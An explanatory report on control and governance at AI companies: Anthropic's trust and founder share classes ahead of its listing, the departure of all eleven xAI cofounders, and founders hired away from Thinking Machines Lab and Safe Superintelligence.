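Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The trust has no owners, and its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect and remove some of the company's directors through a special share called Class T.

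Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so shareholders don't vote on who joins. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. The directors they elect have the same legal duties as other directors of a public benefit corporation. No trustee is also a director, whereas the boards of OpenAI's foundation and company overlap heavily.

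The trustees' power grew in stages, from electing one of five directors to electing a majority. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the last stage would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trustees probably had the right to elect a majority of the board by the middle of 2025.

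The trustees were slow to use their power to elect directors. They elected Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, cofounder of Netflix, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official, joined in February 2026. The trustees' appointees gained a majority, with four of seven seats, only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

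The trustees' appointees held a majority for about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left their appointees with three of the six filled seats. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have won a vote that all three of them opposed. The prospectus gives the trustees a majority of the authorized seats, but their appointees have a majority of the votes only if the trustees keep those seats filled.

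Good candidates may be scarce, because the largest AI companies do business with so many others that an experienced executive can easily develop a conflict, as Kreps apparently did. That is a fair reason to search carefully, but an empty seat favors the founders, and the trustees could have chosen people with fewer business ties.

The trustees' backgrounds have also drawn criticism. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who advises the government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI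 safety body". Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024.

In the trust's defense, its main job is to judge people, and trustees can ask experts about technical questions. Someone who has run a central bank may also be harder to intimidate than a researcher whose colleagues all work at AI companies. This defense is weaker because none of the four directors the trustees elected to the company's board is a safety expert.

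Outsiders cannot fully check how independent the trustees are, because as of October 7 Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that apparently binds the trust. loops pointed out that the voting agreement could restrict which directors the trustees choose, and urged the company to release both. The prospectus, filed later that month, gave more detail about the structure. The trust agreement lets the company, and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, sue to enforce its terms. The public cannot, and because Anthropic is not a charity, no attorney general oversees the trust, whereas two oversee OpenAI's foundation.

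### The founders' share

By September 2026 Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give its seven founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Ordinary supervoting shares would have worked badly for founders who plan to give most of their shares away. Together, the seven own about 10 percent of the company. If their shares carried ten votes each and all others one, they would have about 53 percent of the votes now, but only about 17 percent after giving away 80 percent of their holdings.

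Anthropic instead separated the votes from the founders' wealth. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist. The Founder LLC, which the seven founders own, holds this share. According to Lichtenberg, each founder can keep a say in the share's vote even after giving away 98 percent of their other shares.

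| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9 percent in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The seven founders' company | 50.1 percent on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
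| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders. This is true of general matters, including the election of directors whom the trustees do not choose. But the founders cannot use the Class F share to elect or remove the trustees' directors, who should hold most of the board's seats.

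The Class F share disappears if the Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would then hold the most power. Reaching that point could take a long time, because five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and Dina reports that founders may name confidential, ranked successors. A majority of the remaining founders decides how the Class F share votes, so if only three were left, two of them could cast 50.1 percent of the votes while owning less than 3 percent of the company.

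According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual because it split control between the founders and a body with no money at stake, and because it wrote down what happens when the founders disagree.

### If the founders disagree

No public dispute has tested these rules, and the founders' share has existed only since November 2026. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

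Suppose one founder has left, and the other six split three to three over two candidates for a board seat that the trustees do not fill. Class A shareholders prefer the first candidate by 70 percent to 30. The Class F votes then divide in the same proportion, and the first candidate wins with 70 percent of all votes. If one founder had switched to the second candidate, all the Class F votes would have gone to that candidate, who would have won with about 65 percent of all votes, although most public investors preferred the first.

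Seven founders voting on two options cannot tie, so a deadlock would need an abstention or a third option. If one founder left, the remaining six could tie on any question. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, but they would decide the outcome if the founders deadlocked. Founders who don't want investors to decide therefore have a reason to compromise, while a founder who expects investors to agree has a reason to hold out.

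The deadlock rule covers only shareholder votes. A dispute over who should be chief executive, like the one at OpenAI in 2017, would go to the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no". If the board has seven members, four of them chosen by the trustees, those four could dismiss Amodei without any founder's vote. At OpenAI, the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. If one of the trustees' seats were empty and their three remaining directors voted against the other three, the vote would tie and the dismissal would fail.

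### A vote to remove the trust

Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, because the arrangement was an experiment and might go wrong. The required majority would rise as the trustees gained power. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the unpublished agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

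Suppose Anthropic has 6,000 employees with one Class E vote each, and removing the trust requires the founders' share and two-thirds of the employees' votes. (Both numbers are assumptions, not terms from the filing.) Four of the seven founders could commit the founders' share even if the other three objected, but 4,000 employees would also have to agree, so 2,001 employees could block the removal.

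The exact fraction needed to abolish the trust would matter less in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when about 97 percent of employees signed the letter against the board. If Anthropic's staff were as united behind a dismissed chief executive, they would meet even a nine-tenths requirement. The directors appointed by the trustees could then lawfully dismiss Amodei, and the founders and staff could respond by lawfully abolishing the trust.

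Critics have a good case that the trust can protect the mission only while most founders or enough of the staff support it. Many employees own shares whose price might fall if the board slowed the company down, so they are not neutral.

The best argument for the override is that, without it, trustees who choose their own successors would answer to almost nobody. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals", a description that fits a trust that makes bad decisions as well as one that makes brave ones. The override needs both founders and employees, so investors cannot remove the trust on their own. A formal vote would also be better than a threat to resign, because employees could vote to keep the trust without fearing that their colleagues would all leave for Microsoft. The override also depends on the founders agreeing among themselves. If they split after a dismissal, as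 Sutskever and Altman did, the trustees' decision would be much more likely to last.

### Pressure from outside the voting rules

Microsoft helped to reverse Altman's dismissal although it had no vote at OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's investors could also put pressure on its board because they supply the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom provides computing equipment, offers to help finance it and bought about $1 billion of shares in November. Google, which sells Anthropic computing power and competes with it, bought about $10 billion of shares and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more on certain conditions. A board that wanted to slow the company down might have to renegotiate with these suppliers. But Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it should be much less dependent on any one supplier than OpenAI was on Microsoft.

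Agreement among the founders could also be a problem for the mission. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. In his reading, the company will not slow its research unless its competitors do too, and it expects to lose to them if it cannot use AI to speed up its own development. The founders may be right that a safety-minded company must stay at the front to have any influence. But if they are wrong and still agree with each other, the deadlock rule will not apply, and only the directors whom the trustees choose could object with any force.

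## The departure of all eleven of Elon Musk's cofounders at xAI

All eleven cofounders who started xAI with Elon Musk in 2023 had left by the end of March 2026. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to win control of it, kept control of xAI for himself. By contrast, Anthropic's seven founders share control of their company, and all of them have stayed.

### The mission and the legal form

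Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada in March 2023. xAI launched publicly that July with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". Its website listed twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to Metz and McBride's *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023). Press reports of twelve founders also count Musk. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised the company. At the launch, Musk suggested that an AI would be safer if it was curious than if people programmed it with morality, according to Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*.

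It is hard to say what would violate xAI's mission of understanding the universe, because the company could defend almost any capable AI product as a step toward it. Its legal form, a benefit corporation, was more specific. This is Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, and xAI's stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outsider to assess each year whether xAI was keeping this commitment, and required the company to publish a report.

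By May 2024 xAI had dropped its public benefit status. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. The change probably made little difference to who could hold xAI to its purpose, since usually only shareholders can enforce such duties and Musk controlled the company. But it ended the yearly assessment, which might have been useful later. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on the social network X in the summer of 2025 and flooded the site that winter with sexualized images of people who had not consented to them.

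### Two mergers

In March 2025, xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also owned. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI for $250 billion in SpaceX shares.

Musk said the second merger would help him build data centers in orbit. xAI also needed money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to list on the stock market, calls both mergers transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

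### The eleven departures

The table draws mainly on Nolan's article and Kay's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* (2026). A dash means neither source gives a reason or a next job.

| Founder | Left | Role | Reason or destination | After SpaceX merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Oversaw infrastructure | OpenAI | No |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Researcher, formerly at Google | — | No |
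| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer | Started a venture capital firm | No |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Researcher, formerly at Microsoft | Health | No |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | Led the reasoning team | No reason given in a friendly farewell | Yes |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | Led research and safety | No reason given in a friendly farewell | Yes |
| Toby Pohlen | By mid-March 2026 | Led Macrohard, an office-work agent | — | Yes |
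| Zihang Dai | March 2026 | Worked on the coding product | — | Yes |
| Guodong Zhang | March 2026 | Led coding and image generation | Reportedly lost his main duties first | Yes |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led pretraining, the first stage of building a model | — | Yes |
| Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | Musk's operations deputy | Lost access to company systems | Yes |

Four founders left in the 35 months before the merger, slightly more than the two or three that Carta's founder departure rates predict for a team of eleven. The other seven left within a seven-week period. Any explanation has to account for that cluster as well as the total.

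### Performance reviews and the rebuild

Musk has explained the departures publicly. On February 11, just after Wu and Ba left, he divided xAI into four groups and told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)). At a staff meeting that month he said that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. On March 12 he wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding "from the foundations up". He compared this to Tesla, which became the world's most valuable car company after he ousted one of its founders and rebuilt it. Kay reports that another of his posts appeared to suggest he had fired xAI's cofounders.

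The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that managers from SpaceX and Tesla audited xAI and dismissed several people whose work they judged inadequate. Two people told the Financial Times that Musk had blamed Zhang for problems with the coding product and taken away his main duties. Kay writes that Wu's and Ba's roles had also shrunk, and that Nordeen abruptly lost access to the company's systems. These accounts, which rely partly on unnamed sources, suggest that Musk pushed aside four of the seven founders who left after the merger. Pohlen does not fit the pattern, since he had taken over Macrohard only weeks before he left.

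Musk's account is better evidence that he wanted different people than that the founders had done poor work. He had run xAI from its first day, so any mistakes the founders made happened under him. He had also sold xAI to SpaceX for $250 billion less than six weeks before he wrote that it was built wrong, and The Next Web notes that he had announced a rebuild at least once before.

### Pace, safety and exhaustion

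Other accounts describe founders and staff unhappy with how Musk ran the company. According to the Financial Times, researchers left because they were burned out by his "extremely hardcore" demands or because competitors offered them more, and the remaining staff complained that the upheaval was hurting morale. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models. These claims rest on unnamed sources. Musk's speech about velocity confirms that he was pushing hard for speed, but not that anyone resigned over it.

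The best-documented complaint about safety comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who was not a founder. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim left xAI in September 2025, according to Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reading of the complaint. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI did not prioritize safety, and that he feared Grok could incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

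Grok's behavior that summer partly supports his first fear, but no court has yet tested whether it was the reason he lost his job. His case is also of little help in understanding the founders. Ba, who led safety work, thanked Musk in his farewell post and promised to "stay close as a friend of the team", as quoted in eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. Like Sutskever's farewell to OpenAI, the post is weak evidence, since Ba probably had shares at stake.

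Illness explains one departure. Yang said he was leaving for health reasons, and nothing in the press accounts contradicts him.

### Cash from the merger

Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert outside the company, told Kay that founders who leave in large numbers are either "cashing out" or have lost faith in the management. These two explanations leave out founders whom Musk forced to go.

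The merger made it easier to turn xAI shares into money. *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* (Wang, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who said that each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares and that some executives could take $75.46 per share in cash instead. A founder with 100,000 xAI shares could therefore have received 14,330 SpaceX shares or, if eligible for the cash option, about $7.5 million. The Decoder cites an email, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, telling employees that they could sell their shares back to the company.

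The cluster of departures in February and March is more convincingly explained by Musk's reorganization, which began in the same weeks, than by the chance to sell shares. Founders could have sold their shares and stayed, or kept them and left at any time. Anyone who expected the June listing to go well had reason to keep their shares, and the combined company's value rose from $1.25 trillion at the merger to about $1.77 trillion at the listing. It is not publicly known which founders took cash, but the money probably made it easier to leave a job that had become unpleasant.

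### What vesting could do

None of these accounts gives the founders' vesting terms. On an ordinary four-year schedule starting in March 2023, a founder who left in March 2026 would have earned three quarters of their shares and forfeited the rest.

If a founder owned 0.5% of xAI, a figure invented for illustration, the stake would have been worth $1.25 billion at the merger price, and the unearned quarter about $310 million. The Next Web reports that Meta has offered top researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years, so a founder in demand could have replaced most of that loss by changing jobs. Founders whom Musk dismissed would have had no choice about leaving.

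The merger only slightly raised the cost of leaving, because investors had already valued xAI at about $230 billion in January. It had a greater effect on the shares founders had already earned, which they could now sell or exchange for stock that would soon trade publicly.

### Who could overrule Musk

In public records, nobody inside xAI appears to have had the power to overrule Musk when a cofounder disagreed with him about the product. When Fortune (2023) listed the company's leaders that November, its board section named Musk as director and Birchall as secretary, and included none of the eleven cofounders. xAI described the eleven as founders, but they had about as much formal power as senior employees.

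A deadlock rule would have been useless at xAI because Musk's decision was always final. This spared the company the months of negotiation that OpenAI's founders went through in 2017, and it let Musk change direction quickly. But founders who disagreed with him could not hope to win a vote later, which made leaving more attractive.

In 2017, Musk and his OpenAI cofounders disagreed about whether the cofounders' ability to resign would restrain him. The departures from xAI give some support to both sides. All eleven of his cofounders there left without reducing his control, but he has since reportedly conceded that the company fell behind.

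xAI's founders also left one or two at a time, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023. A joint threat might have worked better, although xAI had no independent directors who could have responded to it. Some employees did follow the founders out. Nolan counted at least six other researchers who left in the same few weeks as Wu and Ba, which fits the Census Bureau research on startups that lose a founder, though here the staff may have had the same reasons for leaving as the founders.

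The merger moved these decisions to SpaceX, where Musk's control is just as firm. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Musk owns most of them. He held 85.1 percent of all votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, his Class B shares alone give him about 81.1 percent after the listing. SpaceX also planned to use Nasdaq's exemption from some governance rules for companies that one shareholder controls.

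Tesla shareholders are suing Musk over Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026, which they say breached his duty to them. In June, SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that SpaceX's prospectus had left out the founders' departures and Musk's statement about rebuilding xAI, and did not discuss whether xAI's assets had lost value (Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)). SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticized SpaceX's governance before, but investors valuing an AI company would reasonably want to know that nearly all its founders had left.

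### What the company kept

Musk kept the computers, the users and access to money. xAI's Colossus data center has more than 200,000 specialized chips, and Grok still reaches people through X. The listing raised $75 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios, or $15 billion a year. The whole combined business, including rockets, had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, so Musk's company now earns a large part of its income by renting computers to a competitor.

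Replacing the researchers has been harder. In March 2026 xAI hired two people from the coding startup Cursor, and Musk apologized to talented applicants whom xAI had turned down and said he would contact them again. A SpaceX executive became xAI's president in April. In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in shares, nearly a quarter of the price it had paid for xAI. Much of that price was for Cursor's product and customers, but it also suggests Musk thought xAI's own coding team had left a lot undone. According to five unnamed insiders cited in Pearl's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026), Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". Turnover continued after the founders left. In November the company laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

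xAI is no longer a separate company. It became SpaceX's AI division, which took the name SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026. Its mission survives as one phrase in SpaceX's mission statement, between making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars", as Fortune (2026) quotes it. Musk can reinterpret or delete that phrase without persuading anyone else who helped to start xAI.

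## Founders hired away from Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Musk pushed several of xAI's founders aside, whereas competitors with far more money hired away four founders of Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) between June 2025 and January 2026. Former OpenAI leaders started both companies, and each raised billions of dollars before it had a product on sale.

### The two companies

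Ilya Sutskever announced SSI in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. His cofounders were Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple. They called SSI "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map" (Fortune, 2024). They wanted to build AI smarter than people, and to do it safely, without selling anything along the way. Their business model would leave safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. That promise depends mostly on the founders keeping their word, since press reports in 2024 described SSI as an ordinary for-profit company.

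SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024. The following spring it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to Inshorts' *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI*.

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta and other competitors. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated aim is to make AI easier to understand and customize. Press accounts list five cofounders: Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Some also include Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI research leader. In July 2025, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, call this the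 largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history.

### Murati's deciding vote

While Murati was negotiating that round, The Information reported that documents shown to investors gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and could outvote the other four directors combined. In a second article, The Information listed decisions this voting power would cover, including whether to accept a takeover offer, dismiss executives or approve their pay. The company has not published its final terms.

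Ordinary supervoting shares let a founder choose most of the directors, but each director then usually has one vote and can turn against the founder. According to *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), the founding team's shares at Thinking Machines would also carry 100 votes each. Together, the two provisions would protect Murati from her directors and from shareholders who wanted to replace her.

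Investors told Garfinkle why someone might accept such terms. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures pointed out that the provision keeps investors from taking control of the company as they gain board seats with each round. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought investors could probably get their money back even if the company failed, because a company like Microsoft would pay a billion or two to hire the team. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that the arrangement defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors would have no real say over a sale.

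Butler's reasoning assumed that a buyer would pay the company for its people, but a buyer can also pay the people directly.

### Andrew Tulloch's move to Meta

Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines in 2025, and Murati refused. The refusal is weak evidence of how much her extra votes mattered, because few directors would have sold a company for a small fraction of what investors thought it was worth.

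Meta then approached the staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Tulloch had turned down an offer worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called that description "ridiculous". He accepted a job at Meta in October. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that, according to a Thinking Machines spokesperson, he left for personal reasons. His final pay agreement with Meta is not public.

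### The dismissal of Barret Zoph

Zoph was the company's chief technology officer. On January 14, 2026, Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired him for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, according to one person who talked to The Information. Other reports gave the reason as "unethical conduct". During the meeting, Luke Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz announced on the company's messaging system that they were quitting. OpenAI said the same day that it had hired all three.

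Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave staff a different account. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Sources close to Thinking Machines told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. Zoph declined to comment.

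The two sides' accounts partly agree. Simo said that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", which means Zoph was talking to a competitor well before he told Murati. Such talks are common and usually legal. Passing on confidential information would be serious, but neither company has published evidence about whether that happened.

The conflict seems to have started earlier. Wired's *Thinking Machines Cofounder's Office Relationship Preceded His Termination* reports, from unnamed sources, that Murati had spoken to Zoph months before about his relationship with a colleague in a leadership role, that Murati and Zoph's working relationship then broke down, and that he began talking to competitors, including Meta. In Wired's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, another source described a long disagreement about "the product, the technology, and the future". A former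 OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, and that frustration about the product's direction had recently eased.

There is some evidence for relationship conflict, task conflict and better pay as causes of the departures. Better pay best explains why several people left in the same week, since OpenAI was recruiting them together, but it explains less well why Murati fired Zoph when he had said only that he might leave. The former researcher also suggested that Simo wanted to hurt the startup's fundraising, which would give OpenAI a reason to pay these people more than their work alone was worth.

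Three of the five founders had left about 15 months after the company started. At the founder departure rates Carta reports, a team of five would lose about one founder over three years.

### Thinking Machines without them

By April 2026, five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). "Founding members" includes early engineers as well as the five cofounders. Business Insider counted seven who went to Meta alone.

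Murati and Schulman, the chief scientist, remained, and the company found replacements. Soumith Chintala, who helped create the widely used AI software PyTorch and had spent 11 years at Meta, became chief technology officer on the day Zoph was fired. TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* examined LinkedIn profiles and found that Thinking Machines seemed to have hired more researchers from Meta than from any other employer.

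In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to a partnership under which Thinking Machines Lab will use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The lab released its first model, Inkling, in July. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the company admitted Inkling was not the best model available and said it had built the model for businesses to adapt. That fits its stated aim, so the loss of three founders does not seem to have changed the company's purpose.

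Around September 2026 the company was negotiating a new funding round of $1 billion or more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. It had reportedly discussed a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, before Zoph and Metz left. The departures may have lowered its valuation, but investors were still prepared to value the company at more than three times its 2025 valuation.

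### Daniel Gross's exit from SSI

In June 2025, press reports said that Meta had tried to buy SSI and, after Sutskever refused, had turned to recruiting Gross, SSI's chief executive. Gross left on June 29 and joined Meta. In a message to staff and investors published by SSI (2025), Sutskever said that Gross's time there "has been winding down" and thanked him for his early contributions. He added that SSI was flattered by the interest from buyers but would see its work through. Sutskever became chief executive and made Levy president. Gross publicly wished the company well.

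Sutskever was blunter in a podcast interview that November. He said he had turned Meta down, but that his former cofounder Gross had, in a sense, said yes, which let him cash out his stake sooner. He also said nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

SSI's founders apparently disagreed about whether to take Meta's money, which was partly a disagreement about the mission, given the company's promises. No public account describes a dispute over safety or over who should lead.

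Gross left almost exactly a year after the founders announced SSI. *Daniel Gross officially departs SSI; Ilya Sutskever takes sole CEO role* (TBPN Digest, 2025) noted that the timing led to speculation that he had waited for a vesting cliff. Under ordinary terms, the first quarter of his shares would have just vested. Tulloch also left about a year after his company started. But neither man's vesting terms are public, and Meta was recruiting aggressively that year, so the timing could be a coincidence. Gross also had an interest in SSI that did not depend on vesting, because NFDG, the investment fund he ran with Nat Friedman, who also moved to Meta, had joined the 2024 round.

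SSI lost less than Thinking Machines did. Its technical staff had always reported to Sutskever, so Gross's exit did not change who they worked for.

In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest in SSI and supply chips that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the investment at about $5 billion and the company's staff at just over 50. SSI still had no product in late August, though one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said a first model was about to appear. Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a launch. The founders had promised to protect the work from this pressure, and that promise will be harder to keep as SSI accepts more money.

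### When a rival pays more than the forfeited shares

Vesting keeps a founder at a company only if leaving would cost her more than a competitor will pay. On an ordinary four-year schedule, a founder who leaves after one year forfeits the three quarters of her shares that have not vested. If her full stake is a fraction *s* of a company worth *V*, she loses ¾ × *s* × *V*.

Meta reportedly offered Tulloch $1.5 billion over six years. If spread evenly, that is $250 million a year, or $750 million over the three years in which the forfeited shares would have vested. At the reported valuation of $12 billion, a founder with a hypothetical 5 percent stake would forfeit $450 million by leaving. She would be $300 million better off at Meta and would still own the quarter of her shares that had vested. Her stake would have to be about 8.3 percent for staying to be worth as much as leaving.

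At the $50 billion valuation that Thinking Machines was reportedly discussing weeks after Tulloch left, the same founder would forfeit almost $1.9 billion, so she would do better to stay if she were sure of that valuation. However, she could not sell the shares yet, and the company might never be worth that much. If she gave it a one in three chance of being worth $50 billion and otherwise expected nothing, the forfeited shares would be worth about $625 million to her, and Meta's offer would again be better. A founder's confidence in the company therefore matters as much as the vesting schedule, and a quarrel with the chief executive can easily destroy that confidence.

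The example doesn't explain why Tulloch left, since his stake is unknown and Meta disputed the figure, but it shows how little such an offer costs a large company. $250 million is about 0.6 percent of the $43.6 billion in cash Meta had left in 2025 after its expenses and investments. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have also offered researchers shares that vest unusually fast, sometimes turning into cash within months.

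Hiring people one at a time also changes who gets the money, because the pay in a job offer goes entirely to the person who accepts it. Investors in a startup normally have the right to be repaid first when it is sold. If Meta had bought Thinking Machines for $1 billion after investors had put in $2 billion, the investors could have claimed the whole price, leaving the founders nothing for their shares.

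Startups have few good ways to stop rivals from hiring their founders. A longer vesting schedule makes a founder more expensive to hire, but a rival can pay the extra. Google DeepMind has enforced non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary, according to The Next Web, but Californian companies such as Thinking Machines mostly can't use them.

Meta also had trouble keeping a founder it had hired. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) reported in September that Tulloch was leaving less than a year after joining. He had delayed his exit until Meta launched its new models, and his reason for leaving was unclear. If his reported pay package had been spread evenly over its term, he would have given up more than $1.2 billion. Sutskever, Levy and Schulman presumably could have had very large offers too, but they stayed where they were.

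### What voting control can and cannot prevent

If the final terms match the reports, Murati's extra votes could stop investors from making her sell the company, as DeepMind's founders had sold theirs, and stop directors from dismissing her, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The votes also let her settle disputes among founders at once. She could fire Zoph without persuading anyone, whereas OpenAI's founders argued for months in 2017 over who would be in charge.

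But Murati's voting control could not keep people at the company. She refused to sell it to Meta, and Meta still hired at least five of the people who worked there. When she fired one founder, a second quit during the meeting where she announced it. As at xAI, one person's control may even have made leaving more attractive to founders who disagreed, although there is little evidence that it drove anyone out of Thinking Machines.

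Supervoting shares create a further problem when their owners leave. A founder who kept 1 percent of a company in shares with 100 votes each would outvote the holders of the other 99 percent if their shares carried one vote each. Companies usually avoid this by converting the shares to ordinary ones when a founder departs. Whether Thinking Machines did so matters more than usual because three of its founders left for competitors.

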